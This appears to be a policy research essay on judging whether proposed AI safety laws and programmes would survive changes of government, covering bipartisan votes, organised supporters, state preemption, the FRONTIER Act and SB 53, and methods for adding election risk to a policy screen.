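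A planner sifting dozens of proposals may prefer a pass mark. A reasonable one is 6 out of 10, with no zero on the inheritance exercise. The CHIPS Act would have met this mark, but the IRA would not have.

### How good is the evidence for each item?

The best-supported predictor of whether a law will survive is how each party voted on it. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik says Ragusa and Birkhead found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that the whole majority party supported than one that half of each party supported, whatever the total number of votes. In their statistical model, as LegBranch summarises it, repeal also becomes more likely after voters remove the coalition that passed the law. That may be why votes from both parties help, since one election is unlikely to remove both halves of the coalition.

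However, a few votes from the other party are common. LegBranch's *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think* reports that, on average, over 60% of the minority party's House members voted for the bills that became law between 1973 and 2014. Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government*, which covers all laws enacted from 1973 to 2016, found that the coalitions behind them were nearly as bipartisan in recent years as in the 1970s. This is why the table requires support from most of each party for full marks.

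Support from both parties seems to protect a law from repeal more than from amendment, given Maltzman and Shipan's result on diverse coalitions. An AI law with a high score could therefore stay in force but lose its strictest requirements.

Patashnik thinks organised supporters matter most in the long run. A policy lasts longer when it encourages businesses or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and when it divides or weakens its opponents. Researchers call this policy feedback. The warning signs are benefits spread thinly over many people and large, immediate losses for a few.

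Most AI safety rules fit that description, because everyone gains a little from a lower chance of disaster while a handful of companies pay. Patashnik makes a similar point about public health rules, which can do a lot of good without creating a broad coalition to defend them. Requiring outside audits might help, because auditing firms would then have a reason to defend the law. Companies that had already paid to comply might also object to letting new rivals avoid that expense.

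The timing of benefits matters too. Some costs of the Affordable Care Act (ACA) were visible at once, but several of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive, which Patashnik sees as one reason for its early unpopularity. A licensing rule would have a worse version of this problem, because its main benefit is preventing a disaster, and people would not see the disaster it prevented.

If Congress has to give some programmes expiry dates, Patashnik advises choosing those likely to gain strong supporters, who will press for renewal. He says programmes with scattered beneficiaries need to last at least ten years. By that reasoning, an AI testing programme should have no early expiry date, because its beneficiaries are scattered.

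Organised groups are no guarantee, though, as the IRA's supporters found.

Polls are mixed evidence of whether a policy will last. Patashnik does not consider polls taken when a law passes very reliable, because people form firm views on complicated issues only after seeing the effects. Polls on particular provisions of a prominent law may do better. From the start, Americans liked the ACA's protection for people with existing illnesses and disliked its requirement to buy insurance. The protection lasted, and Congress removed the penalty for not buying insurance. A poll about licensing or audits is therefore much more useful than one about "regulating AI."

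The main evidence that adoption by states helps a policy survive is a single case. The ACA's expansion of Medicaid gave governors, hospitals and insurers a reason to defend the law, including in Republican states. No study seems to have tested whether adoption by states of both parties predicts survival more generally.

There is no direct evidence that the inheritance exercise works. The closest evidence is the Republicans' public promise to revoke Biden's main AI order, which accurately predicted its revocation. An exercise could give the same kind of information about policies too obscure for a party platform. But the people who volunteer may be more moderate than those who end up in office, so a planner should be more skeptical of a finding that a policy would survive than of a finding that it wouldn't.

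Berry and colleagues found that programmes that had already survived a more hostile Congress had about a 57% lower risk of elimination. A planner can multiply the hazard by 0.43 for such a policy, which raises the average statutory programme's survival from 94% to 97%. Part of this difference probably exists because weak programmes had already been eliminated.

The test has no item for whether a policy works. Ragusa found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective, and regards claims that it does as cover for partisan motives. But Patashnik thinks it matters whether the public sees a policy working. If both are right, good results help a policy survive mainly when voters or organised groups notice them.

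### Voters, officials and donors

Voters of the two parties are closer to each other on AI than their representatives are. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found similar levels of concern among both parties' voters, so an AI safety measure gets 1 point on the voters item. It doesn't get 2, because people who worry about AI may still disagree about licences, audits or a halt.

Voter agreement protects a policy only if officials expect it to affect votes. The polling cited in the debate over the 2028 primaries suggests that many voters do not choose between the parties on AI, so a president could probably weaken an obscure testing requirement without losing many supporters.

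In Congress, the clearest division in 2026 was often between the members who sponsored AI bills and the leaders who decided which bills got a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes several joint efforts that appeared or gained attention in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned of existential risks:

- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.
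- Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill requiring a "kill switch" that a human could use.
- Lieu also privately proposed a bipartisan committee on AI if the Democrats won the House, which they since have.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. A planner who counted only the bills' sponsors would have badly overestimated their chance of adoption.

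Solender notes that cooperation between the parties now tends to follow crises, as it did in the 2021–22 Congress after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Sponsors who sign on to a bill during a crisis may lose interest later, so scoring the bill again after six months is worthwhile.

A screen has to assess donors separately from parties and voters, because donors' money can work against a policy whichever party wins, and a poll of voters would not reveal that opposition. Leading the Future, a campaign group that technology investors and AI executives launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates of both parties who favour light regulation.

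### Scoring three AI measures

The scores below are based on public statements rather than a real inheritance exercise. The first column covers the states' power to regulate AI, which a federal moratorium would have suspended.

| Item | State power over AI | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and sponsors | 2 | Left out | 1 |
| States | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Voters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
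| Organised groups | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inheritance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score out of 10** | **8** | **3.8** | **4** |

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House had passed a ten-year version. Republican-led Texas, Utah and Tennessee and Democratic-led California, Colorado and New York all had AI laws that a moratorium could have affected.

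The vote made opposition to the moratorium look firmer than it was. Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Republican leaders then tried to put a similar block into that year's defence bill. They dropped it after objections from state lawmakers of both parties, parents, faith leaders and unions, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Senate Republican leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in".

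Less than a year after the 99–1 vote, a Republican and a Democrat jointly proposed a draft federal law on AI. It would have overridden California, New York and Illinois safety laws for frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

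The moratorium offered no comparable federal safety rules in exchange, while these later drafts did, so the drafts do not show that 99 senators changed their minds. A vote measures support for one bargain, so the score of 8 applies to a plain moratorium and would be too high for a deal that included federal rules.

**SB 53**, which California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. A Republican government in California is a remote threat to the law, and Congress is a more likely one. Because Congress has never voted on SB 53, the table leaves out the first item.

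New York has a similar law, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Because Democrats run all three states, these adoptions don't show broad support and earn no points until a Republican state joins.

There is no base rate for Congress overriding state AI laws, so the score of 3.8 can't be turned into a probability. The score also covers only the text of SB 53. If Congress replaced the law with federal rules on safety frameworks and incidents, it would lose much of its force, but most of its purpose would survive.

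**The FRONTIER Act.** This House bill came out of the June draft. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the first version was 269 pages long and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found that industry, civil society and labour groups were all opposed. Having one Democratic co-sponsor was clearly not enough to win the party's support.

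Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Its requirements would depend on the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. Scott Franklin, a Republican, stressed that the bill spares small companies, while Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

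If Congress passed the bill as it stands, it would score 4 and have about a 92% chance of surviving a term under a hostile government. That is slightly below the average for programmes created by statute, and it misses the pass mark. The score would reach 6 if most members of each party voted for the final bill and an auditing industry had influence in both parties.

The states item would be harder to improve because the bill sets a single national standard that overrides state laws. The override may help the bill pass, but it would also discourage Republican states from adopting similar laws. If a later Congress repealed the safety rules but kept the override, states could not replace them with their own.

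The bill lapses unless Congress acts before the new members arrive in January 2027, and someone would then have to introduce it again. If every Democratic senator supported it, it would need only four of the 44 Republicans (9%) to pass the Senate, so it could pass and still score almost nothing on the first item.

### Should AI safety stay non-partisan?

Critics of tests like this one argue that support from both parties is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to survive. The ACA passed without any Republican votes and survived. The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 passed with large majorities of both parties, and Congress repealed most of it the next year after older people objected to paying a surtax to fund it. These cases are good reasons to score several items, since the 1988 law would have scored badly on the item on organised groups. They do not refute the tendency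 of party-line laws to fare worse on average.

A stronger criticism is that the test favours weak measures, because lawmakers can often win over the other party by removing whatever it dislikes. Roll Call reports that even the June draft drew a complaint from a safety group, which said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Senate draft goes further than audits and would let the government block unsafe models, but a measure that strict will probably attract more opponents.

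Suppose a strict law is worth 8 points in a screen and has a 70% chance of surviving, while a mild one is worth 4 points and has a 97% chance. Multiplying points by the chance of survival still favors the strict law, 5.6 to 3.9, but a pass mark above 70% would reject it. This is a good reason to use the survival adjustment when there is time, and to keep pass marks for initial screening.

Critics also point out that agreement can vanish. Americans argued about gun control mainly as a matter of crime prevention until the late 1970s, when the National Rifle Association turned to defending gun rights and the issue began to divide the parties. A high score for an AI measure in 2026 could be out of date by the 2028 campaign.

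Defenders of the non-partisan approach draw the opposite lesson from the same history, arguing that if party labels are that powerful, advocates should try hard to avoid them. Patashnik observes that once people see a policy as Democratic, Republicans who might have supported it find it politically difficult to do so.

Some AI safety advocates think Biden's 2023 order had this effect. They say that because an executive order can't have co-sponsors, it committed no Republicans to the policy and gave the party something to oppose. One advocate's rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. Others replied that the order drew attention to safety testing, that Congress seemed unlikely to act, and that Republican opposition was real but shallow.

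Later events partly support both sides. Trump's own June 2026 order on testing suggests that the label was not permanent. But the order is voluntary for developers, and it followed a sudden jump in AI's hacking ability that advocates can't count on happening again.

Staying non-partisan is different from courting whoever is in power. Leicht's *The Real Sycophancy Problem* criticises policy groups that responded to Trump's return by presenting old proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Officials notice the abrupt change, especially from groups with few members who know Republican politics well. A group they had regarded as a source of neutral expertise then looks like another political operator.

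Leicht thinks the other party will punish the same move later. Democrats were looking for a technology policy to set against Trump's, and might reject good ideas that they had come to associate with Republicans. Leicht thinks the most likely outcome is that a group fails to influence the Republicans but sounds so right-wing in trying that the Democrats reject it too.

Groups that think constantly about what the current government will accept tend to discard proposals that can't pass now but might pass in a later Congress. A robustness screen can wrongly reject the same kinds of proposals if the inheritance exercise includes only people close to the present leadership.

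Leicht objects to only some appeals to the party in power. Some proposals naturally fit Republican priorities, such as work on competition with China or on protecting workers. Leicht's advice is for groups whose work has no natural fit, such as those seeking cooperation with China or extensive oversight of AI companies. These groups can keep their independence or help shape the Democrats' position.

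This argument depends on the timeline, because a group convinced that only the years before 2028 matter has little reason to care what a later Democratic president thinks of it. Leicht answers that even if highly advanced AI arrives by 2028, governments will still have to decide how to deploy it and handle its effects on jobs and the balance of power.

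## What political detail costs and when it changes the ranking

Every way of adding politics to a screen adds numbers that somebody has to estimate. Ten goals in nine capability scenarios need 90 scores without politics. Scoring each goal separately under a Republican and a Democratic president doubles that to 180. Splitting by party control of the presidency, the House and the Senate gives eight political combinations and 720 scores.

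Multiplying each goal's scores by an in-force probability takes far less work. The planner estimates two survival rates for each goal, one under a friendly government and one under a hostile government, for 20 estimates in all. The planner also estimates a single probability that party control changes. Together with the original 90 scores, that makes 111 numbers.

At five minutes each, 111 judgements would take one person a little over nine hours, and the full 720 would take 60 hours. The 720 judgements would also be harder to make, since few people have a clear view of how a licensing rule would do under a Democratic president, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate if AGI is 20 years away.

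### How other exercises kept the numbers down

Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for reasoning by hand at four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take. The nine-scenario grid uses two, timeline and alignment difficulty. Adding the presidency, the House and the Senate makes five.

Hua and Belfield's variables allow 486 combinations. CSER's summary of their work, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), describes how they took each variable in turn instead of trying to assess every combination. The variables have only 18 values between them, so this shortcut cuts the number of assessments by about 96%.

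The shortcut also hides interactions between factors. Convergence Analysis points out that if alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20, even if the longer timeline looks better when considered alone. Politics and technology could interact in the same way. A president who closes a testing body does much more damage if AI is advancing too fast for the next president to rebuild it in time.

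*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) used morphological analysis, which lists the possible values of every variable and then removes self-contradictory combinations. Ten of the variables have three values and four have four, which gives 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, or 15,116,544 combinations. Experts rated the impact and likelihood of each value separately rather than scoring the combinations, in 42 completed surveys for impact and 79 for likelihood. A computer then averaged the ratings in pairs and grouped similar pairs into four scenarios.

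The 14 variables have 46 values (the paper says 47), which make 981 pairs across different variables. Adding the president's party would double the combinations to more than 30 million but add only 92 pairs, so including politics would take little extra work. However, averaging two separate ratings can't reveal a combination effect, because people rated each value alone. To find such effects, a planner would have to ask experts about the pairs directly. The method produces scenarios, so somebody would still have to score the goals in them.

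### When one multiplier is enough

For a planner who uses expected value, the multiplier replaces a long sum with a short one:

Σ p(s) × f(x, s) × S(x, s) = S(x) × Σ p(s) × f(x, s)

As before, p(s) is the chance of scenario s and f(x, s) is the goal's score in it. S(x, s) is the probability that the goal is in force in that scenario. The left side needs this probability for every goal in every scenario, while the right side needs only one per goal. The two sides are equal if a goal's in-force probability is the same in every capability scenario and a lapsed policy is worth nothing.

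The first condition often doesn't hold, because a longer timeline contains more elections. As an invented example, suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and licensing matters mostly if progress is fast, while testing is equally useful either way.

| | Fast | Slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing: score | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Licensing: in-force probability | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Testing: score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
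| Testing: in-force probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Multiplying each policy's average score by its average probability of being in force puts testing ahead of licensing, 3.5 to 3.0. Multiplying score by probability within each scenario and then averaging puts licensing ahead, 4.2 to 3.5. The first method undervalues licensing because licensing is most likely to be in force in the scenario where it does the most good. The 1.2-point difference between licensing's two results is the covariance between its score and its in-force probability.

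The planner can easily fix this error by applying the same friendly and hostile hazard rates to the length of each timeline. This gives three in-force probabilities for each goal and requires no new judgements.

If a lapsed policy still has some value, r, the adjusted score becomes:

adjusted score = S × f + (1 − S) × r

Suppose a secure computing centre scores 6, has a 50% chance of remaining in force, and is still worth 3 if a new president revokes the order behind it. Its adjusted score is 4.5. A set of guidelines that scores 5, has an 80% chance of survival and is worthless after revocation gets 4.0. The simple multiplier reverses the order, giving the centre 3.0 and the guidelines 4.0. The value left after revocation, r, can also be negative. A halt that ended suddenly, after companies had stockpiled chips, might leave the world worse off than no halt.

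Planners who count the scenarios in which a goal is good enough get a much more sensible result if they multiply by the in-force probability after counting rather than before. In the small screen, testing reached the success threshold of 5 in eight of the nine scenarios but never scored above 6. If its in-force probability is 80%, multiplying the scores first lowers its best score to 4.8 and leaves it with no successes. Counting first and then multiplying gives 6.4 expected successes.

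### A climate model with elections

A policy can also change who wins the next election, which a fixed multiplier can't capture. *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party* (Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt, 2024) adds elections to a simulated economy with 50 machine makers, 200 consumer goods firms and an electricity company. A green party adopts an ambitious climate policy whenever it governs, and a brown party cancels it.

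They ran each policy in three versions of the model. In one, the green party always governs. In another, a coin flip picks the government every four years. In the third, voters punish the governing party for unemployment, grow tired of long-serving governments and shift toward the green party as the planet warms.

A high carbon tax limited warming to 1.8°C when the green party always governed. Warming reached about 3°C when coin flips decided elections and 3.5°C when voters responded to events. The tax pushed unemployment to 17.6% in its first years, compared with 4.4% without it, so voters often removed the party that had introduced it. The economy then recovered under the brown party, demand for energy rose, and the electricity company built fossil fuel plants that would last 60 years.

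Another policy combined a tax on machine makers, to make them switch to electricity, with a ban on new fossil fuel plants that would begin 16 years after its announcement. This policy did about as well as the high carbon tax when there were no elections, and better when there were. It caused less unemployment, and the electricity company prepared for the ban by building green plants, which kept running when the brown party took over.

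A multiplier would have been roughly right about the damage to the carbon tax, but it would have led a planner to rate the two policies as equal and miss the reason to prefer one. Warming without any policy was 4.8°C, so a proportional estimate for a tax in force half the time is about 3.3°C. The same calculation also gives about 3.3°C for the other policy.

The model is deliberately simple. Each party can reverse the other's policy instantly, and Di Benedetto and colleagues wanted to explore how the system behaves, not to make exact predictions. It is still a good reason to also ask, for the leading goals in an AI screen, whether sponsors would lose votes over the policy and what companies would build while it was suspended.

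### A rule for adding detail

More political detail is worth having only if plausible political values would reorder the leading goals. The planner can check this before scoring any new cells. If goal A leads goal B on capability scores alone, B overtakes it when:

in-force probability of A / in-force probability of B < score of B / score of A

The right side is the threshold. The planner works out the lowest and highest plausible values of the left side. If the threshold lies outside that range, adding detail about elections will not change the ranking.

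A halt scored 5.7 in the small screen, testing 5.1 and licensing 4.9, with the nine scenarios given equal probabilities. Testing might have a 92 to 96% chance of surviving a four-year term if Congress creates the programme by statute, and licensing a 45 to 80% chance if it is a contested regulation. For an international halt, the range might be 77 to 98%. The upper figure is the average for treaties, and the lower is the four-year equivalent of the AI Futures Project's 48% risk of failure over ten years.

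| Leading goal and rival | Threshold | Plausible range | Could politics reorder them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, then testing | 0.90 | 0.80–1.07 | Yes |
| Testing, then licensing | 0.96 | 1.15–2.13 | No |

A planner choosing between testing and licensing can stop there. The choice between the halt and testing deserves more analysis, though not necessarily of elections. The table leaves out the chance that each goal is adopted, and the AI Futures Project gave its own slowdown agreement at most a 15% chance. If a halt's chance is no better than that, testing ranks higher whenever its own chance of adoption is above about 18%, even with the survival rates that most favour the halt. Estimating each goal's chance of adoption could therefore settle the choice without adding any election branches.

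If the threshold test leaves the order open, the planner can weigh the likely benefit of more scoring against its cost:

expected gain = chance that the detail changes the choice × average improvement when it does

Suppose there is a 20% chance that more detail would change the choice, and that the new choice would be half a point better on average. The expected gain is 0.1 points. If the group is about to spend 4,000 hours on a goal worth 5 points, each point takes 800 hours, so the gain is worth about 80 hours.

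If three people score independently at five minutes a cell, splitting the screen by the president's party takes 22.5 extra hours and is worth doing. An eight-way split takes 157.5 extra hours, which is too many unless the finer split is much more likely to change the choice. For a campaign ten times as large, the gain would be worth 800 hours, enough to justify even the eight-way split. The chance of changing the choice is a guess, but the planner can get some idea of it by first trying different political values in the quicker version.

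### Noise in the scores

More cells do not help if people can't score them consistently. Suppose a hostile president really lowers a goal's score by 1 point, and each judged score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between two scores then has an error of about 2.1 (1.5 × √2), roughly twice the effect. A single judge would think the hostile president was better for the goal about a third of the time. Reducing the error to half a point would require averaging the results from 18 judges.

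A finer table does more harm under minimax regret than under expected value. Random errors partly cancel when a planner averages a whole row, but minimax regret depends on a goal's worst cell. If a goal were equally good everywhere, errors of this size would make the worst of nine cells look about 2.2 points too low. With 72 cells (nine scenarios split eight ways), it would look about 3.6 points too low, and the goal might lose because of one careless score.

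Some of this noise may come from judges who know little about AI safety. In the survey by Kilian and colleagues, respondents with only basic knowledge scored somewhat haphazardly, while intermediate and expert respondents varied much less. But experts can agree and still be wrong. If all the judges overestimate how hostile Democrats will be to a security-minded testing body, adding cells repeats the mistake, and adding judges makes the mistaken scores look more reliable.

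A simple check is to ask each judge to rescore the same 20 cells two weeks later, without seeing their first answers. If a judge's scores change by more than the supposed difference between the parties, splitting the table by party will mostly record noise.

### Five designs compared

The table assumes ten goals and nine capability scenarios. The hours and weeks are rough guesses.

| Design | Inputs | Extra labour | What it catches | What it misses |
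|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | Survival rates for each instrument and the chance of a change of party | 21 estimates, about two hours | Large differences in durability | Value left after repeal, and the policy's effect on elections |
| One column for a hostile government | A short description of that government | 10 scores, about half a day with discussion | Goals that collapse under hostile officials | How likely that government is, and when it might arrive |
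| Durability test on three finalists | Votes, polls, state laws and 24 interviews | Two or three weeks | Why one statute might outlast another | Good goals that an earlier stage rejected |
| Full tree, split eight ways | Linked election probabilities and a score on every path | 630 scores, plus the probabilities | Timing, and policies that need control of several institutions | Anything without a branch, such as a new NSA director |
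| Computer exploration | A working model of AI, policy and politics | Months or years | Feedback, and the conditions in which a goal fails | Whatever the model leaves out |

The added column suits planners who distrust election odds if they use minimax regret, which treats it like any other scenario and requires no probabilities. Expected value requires a weight for the column. Weighting it equally as one of ten columns would give a hostile government a 10% chance, when the estimated chance of a change of party in 2028 is 58%.

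The durability test covers details that no average can supply, such as which groups would fight for the policy. But it comes late, so a planner who keeps only three finalists may already have dropped a goal because its legal form has a poor average record, even though this particular policy would have had strong defenders. Keeping any goal nearly tied with the third would reduce that risk.

A full tree makes the most sense when a few elections separate very different outcomes, as with a bill that needs one party to win all of them. The tree can be limited to the finalist goals. Covering two finalists across nine scenarios and eight political combinations takes 144 scores, compared with 720 for all ten goals.

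### Computer exploration and the Colorado River

Robust decision making uses a computer model to test plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. The planners first agree on their aims, the candidate plans and the main uncertainties. They test every plan against every future, look for the conditions in which each plan fails, revise the plans and repeat the process. The revised plans often include actions to take only if certain warning signs appear.

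Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this approach for AI because plans that rely on accurate forecasts can stall when people disagree about the assumptions, or fail when the forecasts are wrong. Mengesha also says that mapping the scenarios and finding credible warning signs takes a lot of work at the start, and that tracking those signs takes money and skilled staff for as long as the plan lasts.

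A recent American application concerns the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people in seven states and Mexico. The rules for running its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) compares five new arrangements with a no-action option. The modellers ran each option through 400 sequences of river flow, according to RiverWare (2026), whose software they used.

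The Bureau of Reclamation's technical appendix, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), sets out two tests. Robustness analysis measures how well an option meets its goals across the whole range of flows, and vulnerability analysis identifies the flows in which it is likely to fail. The Bureau explains in another appendix that it preferred this approach to planning for one assumed future because such a plan may be needlessly expensive or austere if conditions turn out better than assumed.

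The simulations showed several ways to balance water deliveries against storage if conditions improve. In critically dry futures, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. But after four years of consultation, the states had still not agreed on long-term rules. The agency had intended the new rules to last about 20 years, but instead proposed a ten-year framework with fixed principles and limits, within which it would write new operating rules about every two years.

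Aspen Journalism reported that the draft ran to 1,600 pages with 33 appendices. The 400 futures differed in how much water the river carried, but the kind of plan the agency proposed depended mainly on the lack of agreement between the states. An AI screen with thousands of technical futures and no politics could likewise leave out the main influence on which policy is proposed.

The model itself can include politics. *The Effect of Near-Term Policy Choices on Long-Term Greenhouse Gas Transformation Pathways* (2015) simulates an industry whose firms invest in cleaner technology and lobby over the price of carbon, while future governments decide how strict to be. A 2013 RAND technical report on the model starts from the idea that lawmakers have a brief window to act, after which they no longer control the policy.

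In the simulations, emissions per unit of output fell faster when the government returned the revenue from carbon pricing to firms in proportion to their market share. The firms that gained then had a reason to defend the policy. This is weak support for Patashnik's view that policies last when they create supporters, because the modellers drew on the same research when they designed the simulation. The result is more useful as an example of how exploration can suggest changes to a policy, which a multiplier can't do because it only lowers the policy's score.

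No published AI governance screen seems to have used robust decision making with elections in the model. Building one would be hard because there is almost no data on how governments respond to very capable AI, whereas water planners who use the method have decades of data on river flows.

### Objections to modelling turnover at all

Short timelines make elections irrelevant only if the planner is certain that everything important will happen before the next handover of power. Otherwise, the importance of elections depends on how likely the danger is to come after the handover. Suppose a policy has a 90% chance of surviving under the same party and a 50% chance under the other, and the chance of a change in 2028 is 58%. If there is a 10% chance that the danger comes after the handover, turnover lowers the probability that the policy is in force when the danger comes by about 2 percentage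 points, which would reorder only goals that were almost tied. If that chance is 50%, turnover lowers the probability by about 12 points.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027, which is soon enough to matter on almost any timeline. The export controls on Anthropic's models were imposed and lifted within 18 days under one president, so even a planner with very short timelines has to consider whether the current government will keep a policy.

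**The numbers can be falsely precise, especially in a full tree.** If a planner multiplies five estimates and each could be 20% too high or too low, the result could be anywhere from a third of the central figure to two and a half times it, so reporting it as 0.37 would be misleading.

A screen that leaves politics out still assumes a number. It gives every goal a 100% chance of being in force, which is certainly too high for most of them and overstates the odds for executive orders more than for statutes. A planner can avoid most false precision by reporting the threshold at which the ranking changes instead of a score. For example, readers can use their own odds to judge the claim that "testing beats a halt unless the halt is at least 90% as likely as testing to be in force."

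Screening for durability with a pass mark can favor unambitious goals, as the earlier comparison of a strict law with a mild one showed. Multiplying each policy's score by its durability is fairer, because a strong policy can lose some of its score and still rank first.

Policies that withstand turnover don't have to be weak, either. In the simulations by Di Benedetto and colleagues, the policy that held up better under elections included a ban on new fossil fuel plants. The brown party could still delay or suspend the ban, but the policy limited warming more than the carbon tax did, because the electricity company had prepared for it and fewer people lost their jobs. The model makes this look easier than it is, since the simulated government can spend freely on climate policy without hurting the economy. A 16-year preparation period would also be useless against a danger five years away.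 The objection is therefore partly valid on short timelines, where there may be no time to make a strict policy popular.

**Durability is not a benefit when a policy is harmful.** This is the strongest objection, because the small screen scores harmful policies incorrectly. Its scores run from 0 to 10, so a higher chance of survival always raises a goal's total, even in a scenario where the goal does harm. A halt scores 1 when alignment is easy and AI advances slowly, although it might then deny people large benefits and achieve nothing in return. Planners should score goals relative to having no policy and use negative numbers for harm.

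Suppose a policy is worth +8 in half of all futures and −6 in the other half. If it is certain to last, its expected value is 1. If it has a 90% chance of lasting where it helps but only a 20% chance where it harms, its expected value is 3 (0.5 × 0.9 × 8 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 6). Making a policy easy to repeal for good reasons therefore adds a lot to its expected value, provided that it isn't equally easy to repeal for bad ones.

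The Colorado River plan keeps its principles and limits until 2036 and changes the operating rules within them. The Bureau of Reclamation says interim rules let it learn from experience before making later decisions. An AI law could similarly fix the duty to test advanced models and let an agency update the tests every two years. A hostile government could use the updates to make the tests meaningless, so the law would also need a minimum standard that only Congress could lower.
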